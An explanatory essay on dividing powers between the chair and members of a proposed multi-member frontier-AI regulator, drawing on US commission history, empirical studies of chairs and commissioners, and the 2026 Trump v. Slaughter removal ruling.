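# How to Divide Authority Between the Chair and Members of an AI Regulator

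## What a multi-member regulator is and how it decides

A regulatory commission is a public body in which several members hold authority together and decide by vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, are both commissions. In an agency with a single director, the director holds the legal powers and everyone else acts on that person's behalf. Everyone with a vote on a commission is a member, including the chair, who presides at meetings and, in most United States commissions, also runs the staff.

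According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *What's Next for Independent Regulatory Agencies?*, the usual federal pattern is a panel drawn from both parties. Members typically serve overlapping five-year terms, so they do not all leave at once, and the president usually picks the chair. Many statutes add removal protection, which allows the president to dismiss a member only for stated causes. Miller's *Introduction* (1988) treated that protection as the feature that set independent agencies apart from ordinary departments, but the Supreme Court changed the law on removal protection in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026.

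A director can adopt a rule by signing it, but no member of a commission, including the chair, can adopt one alone. Legislators accept this slower procedure for reasons that the legal scholar Phillips collects from judges and scholars in *Commission Chairs*: members with different views have to argue a policy out, an industry must win over a majority instead of one person, and overlapping terms keep policy steadier. These reasons rest on the assumption that members have roughly equal power. Phillips, who surveyed 82 federal commissions, wrote the article largely to dispute that assumption.

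A regulator of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would have six main tasks: setting the thresholds above which a developer falls under its rules, receiving reports of serious incidents, testing models, licensing the private auditors who inspect developers, ordering changes to a model or to the way a company handles it, and fining companies that disobey. As of late 2026, no country or American state appears to have created a dedicated multi-member commission for this work, so the evidence on how a chair and members might share the work comes from regulators in other fields, such as banking, securities, broadcasting and labour relations.

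### The path of one rule

Suppose a five-member AI commission, built on the common American pattern, is considering a rule that developers must report serious incidents within a fixed number of days.

Someone must first draft the incident rule. In most American commissions, the staff take their assignments from the chair, who holds what Phillips calls chief-executive authority, which is control of daily operations, including hiring, budgets and the staff's priorities. A chair who dislikes the rule can keep the staff from drafting it by giving them other work. Another member could in principle draft it alone, but a major rule needs hundreds of pages of explanation to survive in court, and Phillips reports that an ordinary member's personal office has one to five people, if the member has an office at all.

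If the chair wants the rule, the chair sends the draft to the other members before the meeting. SEC chairs traditionally do this thirty days ahead; at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, the custom is seven days. No single member can stop the draft at this point, but a chair who needs two more votes on a five-member commission has a reason to bargain, and the other members get wording changed during this period.

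Unless a statute provides otherwise, the chair alone decides which discretionary items the members vote on, a power called agenda authority. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that a chair could use it to keep anything the president's administration opposes off the schedule. Phillips found only one federal commission, the Federal Election Commission, where any member may call a vote on any item. Without that right, four members out of five might favour the incident rule and never get to vote on it. They can retaliate by voting down the chair's own proposals until the chair gives way, but Phillips reasonably objects that members should not have to defeat rules they support to get a vote on another.

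The chair's authority over the agenda has limits. Some commissions only judge cases that other agencies bring, and their chairs have almost no agenda authority because they don't choose the cases. Statutes also require votes on certain matters, often including the budget and the appointment of senior staff.

The chair has one vote. A decision is valid only if a quorum, the minimum number of members required, takes part. Under the default in American law, a majority of the members is a quorum, and a majority of that quorum decides. Phillips traces this default through Supreme Court decisions from the nineteenth century onwards. On a commission of five, three members are enough for a meeting, and two of those three can adopt a rule. Three opponents can block it by voting against it or by staying away, which leaves the other two without a quorum. A legislature can set different numbers in the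 statute.

Even after a majority votes, the chair may be able to block its decision, because the staff still have to send the text to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In December 2021 three Democratic members of the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, tried to issue a request for information over the objection of the only other member, its Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams. The agency's general counsel, who like the rest of the staff reported to the chair, refused to allow publication. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised in July 2022 that the chair had no authority to prevent a majority from deciding. By then McWilliams had left, and the opinion, as Phillips complains, did not suggest how a majority could act when a chair refuses to hold a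 vote.

An American rule normally goes through this process twice, first as a proposal for public comment and then as a final text. The incident rule would have to get past the chair's control of drafting and the agenda both times, so a majority that forced through the proposal could still fail to get the final rule adopted a year later.

### Powers that need a vote and powers that do not

When President Harry Truman reorganised the federal commissions in 1950, he explained in a message to Congress how he was dividing their work between the whole commission and its chair (Truman Library, 1950). The commission kept the power to decide policy, issue rules and judge cases. These are collegial powers, which only the commission can use, and only by vote. The chair took over the daily direction of the staff. Hiring, assigning work and spending are administrative powers, which let the chair run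 the organisation but not decide what it legally requires of anyone outside it.

In practice the groups overlap. Phillips argues that staff carry out many of a commission's responsibilities, perhaps most, without a commission vote, including advising companies, approving filings, publishing guidance, and conducting inspections and investigations. The guidance does not have the force of law, but companies tend to follow it because they don't want to risk the consequences of ignoring it. So a chair who holds only administrative powers can still change how an industry behaves by choosing what the staff advise and whom they investigate.

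Some of this work rests on delegated authority, which is power that a commission lets its staff or a single member use on its behalf. An AI regulator would need much of it, since five members can hardly vote on every incident report or model test. The usual safeguard is a right of recall. At the SEC, one member's vote can bring a delegated action before the full commission, and the Federal Reserve Board has a similar rule. Phillips notes that this safeguard has a gap, because a member can call up an action the staff took but not one they declined to take.

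A chair's authority as chief executive does not always come from a statute. The act that created the FDIC does not specify who runs its daily operations, which implies that the whole board is responsible for them. Phillips reports from personal knowledge that the chair runs them. If a drafter does not specify who runs the agency, the chair may therefore end up doing so even if the drafter did not intend it.

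### How chairs came to run the staff

In the first years of the republic, according to Miller, Congress tried to administer the country through multi-member bodies, then turned to single executives when those bodies proved ineffective. Congress returned to the multi-member form in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. It gave the members of its first commissions equal authority over both management and policy.

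That was workable while the staffs were small. By 1950 the smallest of seven major commissions employed more than 600 people and the largest more than 2,000, many of them engineers, accountants and lawyers whose work somebody had to coordinate. In 1949 the Hoover Commission, a temporary body under former President Herbert Hoover that studied how the executive branch was organised, found that members of the regulatory commissions had "sometimes" performed executive duties "badly", and that the effort had got in the way of regulating. Its first recommendation for these agencies was to give all administrative responsibility to the chair. Truman quoted the finding in a second message of the same day, also at the Truman Library (1950), and added that shared management had made some commissions slow and indecisive. He gave no figures for delay or cost. The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on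 the judgement of experienced people, not on a comparison of commissions managed in different ways.

On 13 March 1950 Truman sent Congress 21 reorganisation plans, seven of them for regulatory commissions. *Reorganization Plan No. 8 of 1950* (Statutes at Large, 1950), which covered the FTC, is typical. It gave the chair the commission's "executive and administrative functions", above all staffing, spending and the distribution of work. The chair had to follow the commission's general policies, and the members kept control over the broad division of the budget and could veto the chair's appointments to head major units. The plans also gave the president the power to designate the chair at the four commissions where the law did not already do so. Truman insisted that the commissions lost nothing of substance.

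Each plan would take effect after about two months unless a majority of the full membership of either house voted against it (49 votes in the Senate). The plan for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which decides disputes between unions and employers, ran into trouble first. Congress had given the Board an unusual structure in 1947. A general counsel, whom the president appointed and the Board did not control, decided which cases to prosecute, so that the same people would not both bring a case and judge it. Truman's plan abolished that office. In a telegram to the Senate on the day of the vote (Truman Library, 1950), he called the arrangement a "two-headed freak." He also reminded senators that Robert Taft, who led the opposition, had proposed a year earlier to end the general counsel's independence.

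Taft's reply, in the Congressional Record (1950), is the part of the debate that matters most for a drafter today. He said that he had agreed, with great doubt, to hand the powers back to the Board, and that handing them to its chair was much worse. He did not object to a chair who kept the accounts and ran the office. But the plan transferred "executive" functions as well as administrative ones, and he thought "executive" was broad enough to cover the decision to prosecute. The Board's own chair, Paul Herzog, had testified that this decision would remain with the Board. The two men best placed to know what the text meant therefore disagreed about who would decide whether to open a case.

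Taft also argued that, whatever the law said, everyone who worked on prosecutions would consult the chair on every major question. The chair would appoint and supervise all of them (about 1,200 people by Taft's count, 800 by that of his ally Senator John McClellan), and they would not want to fall out with the man who could dismiss them. The chair would become "boss of the whole show", taking orders from the president.

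The Senate rejected the plan by 53 votes to 30. A footnote to Statutes at Large's *Reorganization Plan No. 9 of 1950* (1950) dates the decision to 11 May, but Voteview's *81st Congress > Senate > Vote 330*, an entry in a database of roll calls, dates it to 12 May. Much of the debate concerned the general counsel, and whether a president should be able to undo a three-year-old statute through a reorganisation plan, so the result should not be read as a verdict on strong chairs in general. McClellan, who had served on the Hoover Commission, told the Senate that the commission had never recommended abolishing the office. Taft had doubts about the scheme but expected to vote for most of the other plans.

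On 17 May the Senate rejected two of the other plans, those for the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The vote against the FCC plan was 50 to 23 by Voteview's count, one more than the minimum needed to reject it. An attempt to block the FTC's plan failed on 22 May by 34 votes to 37, also by Voteview's count. Two days later the plans for the FTC, the SEC, the Federal Power Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board took effect.

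Congress later gave many more chairs the same administrative powers, still expecting majorities to set policy. Phillips concludes that Congress misjudged the effect, because a chair who controls both the staff and the agenda can keep a majority from enacting anything the chair opposes. Taft had feared something similar, although he was thinking of prosecutions and Phillips mostly of rules. The 1950 plan for the FCC was defeated, but Glen Robinson, a former member of the commission, wrote in 1988 that its chair and a handful of staff usually exercised "nearly total control" over its basic policy agenda.

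## Choosing between a strong chair and equal members

In what Phillips calls the strong-chair model, the chair holds both chief-executive authority and agenda authority. In the equal-member model, all members have roughly equal power to direct staff and call votes. Most commissions fall somewhere between the two, partly because of custom and personality. A drafter can control the statute but not these influences, and Phillips's main contribution is a count of what American statutes provide.

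### What the statutes provide

Phillips compiled his list of 82 commissions from a government sourcebook, a government manual and an internet search, and kept only bodies whose leaders need Senate confirmation. He included only commissions that existed in 2021, so the list omits the Interstate Commerce Commission and other abolished bodies. He classified 23 as regulatory, which issue binding rules for private parties; eight as adjudicatory, which only judge cases that other agencies bring; and 51 as executive, which provide services or advice.

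He read each commission's founding statute to see whether the chair runs the agency and whether the other members can put items on the agenda. He credited a chair with some chief-executive authority if the statute named the chair as head of the organisation, let the chair pick the executive director who runs the staff, or did not specify who runs the agency.

| Type of commission | Number | Statute names the chair | Chair picks the executive director | Statute does not specify | Chair has some authority |
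|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 23 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 21 |
| Adjudicatory | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Executive | 51 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 82 | 32 | 5 | 12 | 49 |

Phillips's introduction puts the count at 22 of the 23 regulatory commissions, but his tables support 21. The exceptions are the Federal Election Commission and the NLRB, whose chair Truman tried to strengthen in 1950.

The weakest part of this method is how it treats statutes that don't specify who directs the agency. Phillips knows from experience that the chairs of several of the twelve commissions with such statutes direct their agencies, and he infers that the rest do too. Without those twelve, the total drops from 49 to 37, less than half of the 82, and the regulatory count drops from 21 to 15. But five of the six regulatory bodies among the twelve are unusual. Two are councils made up mostly of the heads of other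 agencies, two are insurance corporations that Congress modelled on the FDIC, and one has never had confirmed leaders. Excluding those five, the statute puts the chair in charge at 15 of the remaining 18 regulators, so the finding holds for ordinary regulators whether or not one accepts Phillips's inference.

Statutes are also an imperfect guide to practice. Phillips counts the Federal Reserve Board as a strong-chair commission because its statute makes the chair the "active executive officer", but he describes eight committees through which its governors oversee staff and direct them to develop policy for the full board. His count therefore measures how much power a chair could claim, and a chair may use more or less than that.

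Agenda authority is divided more unevenly. Members other than the chair have some of it at 14 of the 82 commissions. At nine of those 14, several members must act together, or only one particular member has the power. At the other five, any single member can force some kind of vote, but at four of them the right is narrow. Members of the Federal Reserve Board and the SEC can only recall delegated actions, and members of the FTC and the NLRB can only force review of litigation that they started themselves. The exception is the Federal Election Commission, whose statute provides for meetings "at the call of any member". Phillips reads this as a right to put any matter to a vote, but a stubborn chair might read it differently.

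Phillips treats the 33 commissions whose chairs lack chief-executive authority as equal-member commissions, but only eight of them give the other members any say over the agenda, so the label overstates the members' equality. The members of the first commissions were equals, but hardly any American regulator has fully equal members today, so there are few current examples to compare with the strong-chair model.

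### How often chairs dissent

In a 2010 paper that Phillips cites, Eric Hunnicutt and Adam Candeub examined 9,279 FCC orders and found that the chair had dissented or concurred separately, in whole or in part, in only 119, or about 1.3 per cent. This rate seems to be a direct measure of a chair's power.

The chair's low dissent rate is hard to interpret because the chair decides which orders come to a vote. A chair who dominates the other members will rarely dissent, because the commission votes only on proposals the chair likes. A weak chair who has to rewrite every draft to win two more votes will also rarely dissent, because that chair can still withhold any draft that has become unacceptable. The chair would also rarely dissent on a commission whose members agree on most things. And the 9,279 orders don't include proposals that a majority wanted but the chair never scheduled, which are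 the cases in which agenda authority would matter most.

Phillips also cites a slightly more informative finding by Keith Brown and Candeub. Under a Democratic chair, Democratic members were more likely to vote in favour and Republicans were more likely to dissent. The pattern reversed under a Republican chair. This fits the idea that the agenda's content changes with the chair, but we can't infer from it what the members would have adopted if they had set the agenda themselves.

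### How long members stay

If the other members have little to do, we might expect them to leave sooner. Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, looked for this pattern in the records of eleven important commissions, from the founding of each to early 2022. They extended a database by the political scientist David Nixon, and their data covered 684 members, excluding those still serving.

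Across the whole period, the average member served 5.3 years. Among members other than chairs, the average fell from 6.0 years for those appointed in the 1980s to 5.1 in the 1990s, 4.8 in the 2000s and 3.9 in the 2010s. Feinstein and Zaring compared 1980–1999 with 2000–2019 and found that the average for these members fell by 1.2 years, a drop too large to put down to chance, while the average for chairs stayed at about five and a half years. They report declines at nine of the eleven commissions in their table, but at eight in their text.

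Some of the recent fall probably comes from the method. The data cover only people who had left office by early 2022, so they include a member who joined in 2018 and quit after two years but omit one who joined the same day and served a full five-year term. This lowers the average for the 2010s but has little effect on earlier decades. Feinstein and Zaring also classified people by whether they held the chair when they left. Someone who served five years as an ordinary member and then two as chair therefore counts as a chair with seven years' service, which exaggerates the gap between chairs and everyone else.

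Members can also serve for a short time without leaving early. At some commissions a new member's term starts when the predecessor's term expires, even if the Senate takes another year to confirm anyone, so slower confirmations would shorten service. Feinstein and Zaring note that confirmations have become slower, but they don't calculate how many members left before their terms ended. The closest figures come from earlier research by Neal Devins and David Lewis, which they cite. After a change of president, members from the new president's party left on average eleven months before the end of their terms, and members from the other party four and a half months before.

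Feinstein and Zaring "suspect" that stronger chairs and shorter service are connected, but they also point to party polarisation and growing interference from the White House, Congress and the courts. Phillips (2024), in *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions*, more confidently blames the strong-chair model for shorter service and finds it unsurprising that members leave jobs with so little influence.

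The strong-chair model may well make members' jobs less attractive, but their own table shows that it can't be the whole explanation for shorter service. Service at the FTC began getting shorter in the 1930s, well before Truman's plan gave its chair control of the staff. It has been getting shorter at the NLRB since the 1960s, although the NLRB is one of the two regulatory commissions where Phillips finds no strong chair. At the FCC, a standard example of an agency with a dominant chair, service has lengthened slightly since the 1980s. The table doesn't show how much of the overall decline is due to the strong-chair model.

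### Speed and clear instructions

The best argument for a strong chair is speed. A chair who controls the staff can open an investigation or publish guidance without first negotiating with four colleagues. Binding rules are slow under any arrangement. Feinstein and Zaring cite research showing that moving from proposal to final rule takes nearly a year at the SEC and nearly two at the FCC. If an AI regulator learned of a new way to evade its tests, a chair who could direct the staff to write a warning could alert developers within days, though changing the rule might take a year or more.

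The same control lets a chair slow work down, so a strong chair makes the regulator faster only at what the chair wants done. Phillips cites research on James Miller, an FTC chair who stalled rules because he objected to making policy through rules at all.

A second argument is that employees need one boss. If one member tells investigators to pursue a case and another tells them to drop it, the investigators can't obey both. A committee that advised the Hoover Commission in 1949 complained of bureau chiefs with "five or more masters". It also found that commissions used their meetings to discuss leaves of absence and which employee to send to an outside event. Marshall Breger and Gary Edles, who Phillips says have done the most work on commissions of any scholars, conclude that no alternative to a chair as chief executive is "genuinely workable".

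The evidence supports a single line of command, but the person at the top need not be the chair. Some commissions have an executive director whom all the members appoint and who answers to all of them. At the Interstate Commerce Commission, according to Phillips's 2024 article, each member oversaw one or more of the thirteen bureaus, so every bureau had one superior, and the chair's only extra power was to approve expenses. American commissions usually let the person who directs the staff also control the agenda, but the need for one boss doesn't justify this. Employees can take orders from the chair while any three members keep the right to put a rule to a vote.

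### Deliberation

The usual argument for equal members is that people who must persuade one another make better decisions. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 2018 that a commission can do only what its middle member will support, and that this protects the public from any one official's excesses.

Phillips is unpersuaded, even though he wants to strengthen the other members. Suppose a commission has three progressives and two conservatives. The three can settle every question among themselves and ignore the other two. The most moderate of the three is the commission's median member, and a compromise among the three may end up further left than that member would like. Phillips also cites research suggesting that group discussion can push people towards extremes, and Cass Sunstein's conclusion that no systematic evidence shows deliberating groups usually succeed in pooling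 what their members know. He adds that a chair who decides alone still does so after plenty of debate with expert staff, other agencies, the White House and the public.

He is probably right that deliberation also happens outside the commission. But an employee's disagreement with the chair isn't interchangeable with a voting member's, because only the employee depends on the chair for promotion. The difference matters most when the chair has already made up their mind.

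American commissions are also a poor test of deliberation because the law discourages it. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires commissions to hold certain meetings in public, so Phillips doubts that much private debate takes place. Feinstein and Zaring explain that a chair can talk privately with the staff but not with a group of fellow members, and so has a reason to consult the staff instead. A legislature that wants the members of an AI regulator to deliberate would have to consider open-meetings rules as well as the chair's powers.

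Phillips therefore bases his case for reform mainly on majority rule. He argues that if Congress gives authority to five people, it makes little sense to let one of them defeat the other four, whether or not five people decide better than one.

### Capture, continuity and recruitment

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The traditional view is that commissions resist capture because an industry must win over a majority. Phillips considers what happens if it wins over only the chair. In his equal-member model, the chair can keep rules the industry opposes off the agenda but can't direct the staff. A captured strong chair can block the same rules and also have the staff issue guidance that favors the industry or drop investigations. If the industry captures a majority but not the chair, it can defeat rules under either model.

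He concludes that equal members offer better protection, but admits that the comparison is simplistic. It assumes that chairs are equally easy to capture under both models, though a chair with a large expert staff might be harder to mislead. It also ignores the danger that ordinary members with few staff will depend on lobbyists for information. Both problems would be serious for an AI regulator. Much of its work, such as testing models and reading incident reports, would happen without a vote, so a captured chair could do a lot of damage quietly. Many of the experts on the most capable models work for the companies that build them, so a member without technical staff would have few other people to ask.

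In Seila Law (2020), the Supreme Court relied on the claim that commissions keep policy steady, contrasting the FTC's staggered terms with the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Phillips replies that policy can change abruptly under a new chair, who immediately controls the staff and the agenda. He doubts that the equal-member model would be much steadier in practice, and he doesn't think continuity should influence the design anyway. If companies need time to adjust, a legislature can delay when new rules take effect. Feinstein and Zaring give continuity more weight because, they argue, Congress deliberately chose long, fixed terms to secure it. Both articles predate Trump v. Slaughter, so any argument that depends on removal protection needs checking against that ruling.

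The dispute over recruitment goes back to 1949, when critics of the Hoover proposals warned that good people would not want to serve under a powerful chair. The advisory committee answered that able people prefer a well-run commission, and that the other members would keep their full authority over policy. If Phillips is right about how the model works today, they have not kept it. He notes that a commissioner earned at most $221,400 when he wrote, while a law firm partner could expect well over $1 million. A professor in their mid-thirties told him that the president would rather appoint someone like their dean, and that the dean would accept only the chair. This is one anecdote, and the figures on length of service don't settle the question. Still, an AI regulator would presumably have the same trouble hiring senior researchers as members, and it could do little to raise the job's status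 if members had no staff and no control over what they voted on.

Phillips concedes that strong chairs have another advantage, which is that Congress can hold one person responsible for the agency's performance while the other members can still raise the alarm if something goes wrong.

### Keeping the chief executive and limiting the chair

Phillips would leave the chair in charge of the staff rather than return to the equal-member model, but he proposes five reforms that would let the other members oversee, overrule and replace the chair. He expects sitting chairs to resist giving up power, so Congress would probably have to act. A legislature creating a new regulator would not face this resistance because there would be no sitting chair.

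One reform is to let the members choose their own chair. Phillips acknowledges that this may conflict with the Supreme Court's view of presidential control. The Court has since taken up removal again in Trump v. Slaughter, which strengthens his reason for concern.

Another option is to give each member a larger personal office. He thinks five policy aides may be too few at the biggest regulatory commissions, while part-time members may need none. At an AI regulator, the aides' expertise would matter as much as their number, because a member with five lawyers still could not check the staff's account of a model test.

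He would also require large commissions to form committees, at least one for each member, and offers two patterns. The Interstate Commerce Commission split into divisions of at least three members, which could decide cases in their own area, subject to appeal to the full commission. At the Federal Reserve Board, committees supervise staff and prepare proposals for the full board. Lael Brainard, for several years the only Democrat there, led the committee on payments, and her colleagues looked to her for guidance on modernising the payment system. Phillips suggests that the SEC could use divisions like the Interstate Commerce Commission's, but those suited a commission of eleven. Three members are already a majority on a commission of five, so the Federal Reserve's pattern would fit a five-member AI regulator better.

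A fourth reform would require the government to publish members' separate opinions alongside the official text of a decision. Congress imposed this duty on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission after its members voted three to one against printing a colleague's dissent in the Federal Register. The rule proved useful in 2019, when the commission settled a case against Kraft Foods on terms that barred both sides from commenting. Two members explained their votes anyway, and Kraft asked for a finding of contempt. An appeals court refused, partly because the statute gave the members a right to publish. AI developers may well ask for similar terms when they settle. To stop a dissenter from delaying a decision, a drafter could copy a former NLRB rule that released the majority's decision two weeks after a deadline for circulating dissents, even if a dissent was unfinished.

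The remaining reform would give members more control over what the commission votes on. At a minimum, Phillips would let a majority put any item on the agenda and direct the staff to draft it. He would also consider letting a single member force a vote on whether to disapprove something the chair has done. Feinstein and Zaring would let every member add items or, if that proved unwieldy, require the agreement of a group smaller than a majority, as the Supreme Court does when four of its nine justices agree to hear a case. On a commission of five, requiring two members would let a minority raise items without allowing one member to fill every agenda. But only the majority's power over both the agenda and the staff guarantees that a rule with three supporters is drafted and voted on.

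## Deciding who appoints and removes the chair and members

A statute can provide for a chair to be chosen in four ways. The head of government can designate one of the members or nominate a chair whom the legislature must confirm, the members can elect one of themselves, or the post can rotate. Until June 2026, an American drafter could make the chair dependent on the president while keeping the other members independent. Trump v. Slaughter ended that option for most federal regulators, so anyone deciding how the chair is chosen must now consider how easily the president can dismiss the other members.

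### Four ways to choose a chair

Presidential designation is the most common way to choose the chair of an American regulator. Phillips found that the president names the chair of 13 of the 23 regulatory commissions without a further Senate vote. Across all 82 commissions, he found 25 where the president has no formal role in choosing the chair. Rubinstein's *Chairpointment* lists 37 multi-member agencies, 27 of which have chairs who need no separate confirmation.

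A president can designate a new chair quickly, as President Trump did at the FTC on his first day in office in January 2025. Lina Khan, who had been chair under President Biden, could have stayed on as an ordinary member, but she followed custom and resigned a few weeks later. Because the president can replace a designated chair so easily, the chair has good reason to do what the president wants.

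The Senate confirms the chairs of the other ten agencies on Rubinstein's list, including the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, specifically as chairs. This lets senators question a nominee about running the agency as well as voting on its decisions. Confirmation also takes time, and a president may be able to avoid the delay by naming an acting chair. Rubinstein reports that the Justice Department assumes the president can do this where no statute provides otherwise. A drafter who wants to prevent presidents from bypassing confirmation should therefore specify who acts as chair until the Senate confirms one, and for how long.

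Election by the members is the oldest American method of choosing a chair. Thomas Cooley headed President Cleveland's list of appointees to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, but he became chair only when his colleagues elected him at their first meeting. The FTC's members also elected their chair under the original act of 1914, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor notes in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Election can make a chair keep a majority satisfied, but only if the statute lets the members vote again. Until 1910, the Interstate Commerce Commission's chairs held the post for as long as they remained members, so their colleagues voted on each chair only once.

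In 1911 the same commission switched to yearly rotation by seniority. The Federal Election Commission and the Election Assistance Commission rotate their chairs annually today and pay them the same as other members. Rotation stops any one person from gaining lasting control over the staff. At an AI regulator, it would also stop any chair from both hiring a team of model testers and overseeing its first year of work. Much of the chair's practical power would probably pass to whichever senior employee stayed longest.

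Around 1970, Congress let the president designate the chair of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Critics as different as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and free-market economists had complained that the industries the commission regulated had captured it. Rubinstein presents the change as a way to make the commission more accountable. Congress still abolished the commission in 1995, so its history is weak evidence about which method of choosing a chair better resists capture.

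### What a fixed term for the chair adds

A statute can also give the chair a term of, say, four years. The term sets a date on which the chair must be reappointed or leave, and it makes clear that the post isn't automatically vacant when a new president takes office. Lawyers disagree about whether it has any other effect.

Sotomayor cites Marbury v. Madison (1803), where Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the executive could not remove at will an officer with a five-year term. The majority in Slaughter replies that Marshall was writing about a local magistrate in the capital, who used judicial power rather than the president's. It also points out that James Madison added "unless sooner removed by the President" when he proposed a term of years for a Treasury official. On this reading, a term limits how long someone may serve but doesn't guarantee them the full term.

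Fixed terms used to offer more protection in practice. Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in his concurring opinion that the statutes of the SEC and the Federal Election Commission contain no formal removal protection, yet this generally did not stop the agencies from being independent. Chairs had less protection than members. In 2001 the Justice Department advised that the president could remove the chair of the Consumer Product Safety Commission from that post without cause, even though the statute protected the commission's members. After Slaughter, a fixed term is unlikely to stop a president from replacing the chair of any federal commission that regulates private companies.

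### Trump v. Slaughter

After Khan resigned, the FTC had two Republican and two Democratic members. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of Humphrey's Executor v. United States, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC member, two years into a seven-year term. The Court held that the dismissal broke the statute and that the statute was constitutional, because the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress gave many later commissions the same protection.

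On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled Humphrey's Executor by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasons that presidents need others to help carry out the laws, and that helpers a president can't dismiss can use the president's power against the president's wishes. Roberts argues that the First Congress accepted this in 1789, when it created the first departments, and that the Court confirmed it in Myers v. United States (1926).

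The Court held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them in-house and sues in federal court. Roberts writes that an agency does executive work whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". A federal AI regulator that set binding thresholds, ordered changes to models and fined developers would plainly meet that description.

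Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answers that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Alexander Hamilton told voters during ratification that the Senate's consent would be needed to "displace" officers. She argues that the debate of 1789 was about whether the president had any removal power without a grant from Congress, not whether Congress could limit that power. From 1887 onwards, Congresses and presidents created dozens of commissions whose members were protected from removal. Roberts replies that a long-standing practice can still be unconstitutional, and that Hamilton may have meant "replace". The historical dispute is now settled for drafters, whichever side had the better argument.

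Gorsuch agrees with the result but worries about its consequences. Congress gave these commissions broad power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed their members were protected from removal, and the president now controls that power. Congress would find it hard to take that power back, because a president can veto the bill. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit how much lawmaking Congress can hand over. No other justice joined his opinion, but it is a reason to define an AI regulator's powers precisely. A statute that only required the regulator to make frontier AI safe would be open to the challenge he describes.

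### What the Court left open

Courts have yet to settle several questions that affect a commission's design. The majority declined to decide whether judges of the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, which sit outside the ordinary federal judiciary, may keep their protection from removal. An AI regulator's penalty cases might therefore go to a separate tribunal with protected judges, but this would be risky because the same opinion treats the FTC's in-house judging as executive.

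Roberts also accepts that a body with no executive power may have members protected from removal, and that Congress may create agencies to help it with its own work. He cites an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". On that basis, the members of a body that only studied AI incidents and reported to Congress might keep their protection. Sotomayor is less sure, and her list of commissions that will probably become purely executive includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters.

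Party balance is another open question. The FTC's statute allows no more than three of its five members to come from one party, and the Court struck down only the removal clause. But Sotomayor points out that a president can evade the rule by dismissing every member of the other party. The two Republicans left at the FTC comply with the rule because it doesn't require anyone to fill the empty seats. A later court might also question the rule, given Roberts's statement that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people the president can't work with.

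The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court didn't explicitly address officials whom an agency's leaders appoint, and it is unclear whether the president can now dismiss them directly. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thinks the opinion's language is broad enough to reach virtually all federal employees. To protect the regulator's work, a drafter could give control of the staff to an executive director whom all the members appoint. The chair still couldn't dismiss the director alone, but the president might be able to.

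### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court decided Trump v. Cook. Trump had dismissed Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve Board, this time claiming to have cause. A district court ordered that she keep her post while her case continued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift the order. The Court refused, by five votes to four according to Ballotpedia.

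Commentators describe the scope of the ruling differently. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, says the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' removal protection because the Federal Reserve has a "distinct historical tradition". That tradition comes from the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. The Court had already used it to set the Federal Reserve apart in a May 2025 order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

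On either description, the exception would be of little use to an AI regulator. The Court based it on the history of central banking, not on a general need for expertise, and a new agency has no eighteenth-century predecessor. The regulator's supporters could still argue that decisions about frontier AI need as much protection from short-term politics as decisions about interest rates. Sotomayor finds the Court's reliance on history arbitrary, and she may be right. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* reports that she called the majority's approach "a half-baked theory of executive power".

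### What votes and information are worth without protection

Before Slaughter, a president could replace the chair but had to keep the other members until their terms ended. Those members could vote down the chair's proposals or, with enough votes and some control over the agenda, adopt their own. Now the president can dismiss them too, so a chair who faces a hostile majority can ask the White House to remove its members.

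This weakens a member's right to force a vote more than any other right, because the president can dismiss the member between the request and the meeting. Many members won't make the request at all. The Court in Humphrey's Executor observed that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence", and overruling the case doesn't make that less true.

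Information is harder to take back. A dismissed member still knows about any alarming test result they have read and, depending on the secrecy rules, may be able to tell a legislative committee about it. Any dissent they have published also remains public. The rights to receive information and publish dissents are more useful if they operate early and automatically, so that members receive a test report when the chair does, without asking.

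Rules about how many votes a decision needs keep most of their legal force, because they restrict what the agency can do, not whom the president can dismiss. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress imposes on agencies. The Service suggests that Congress could require more than a simple majority, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other party.

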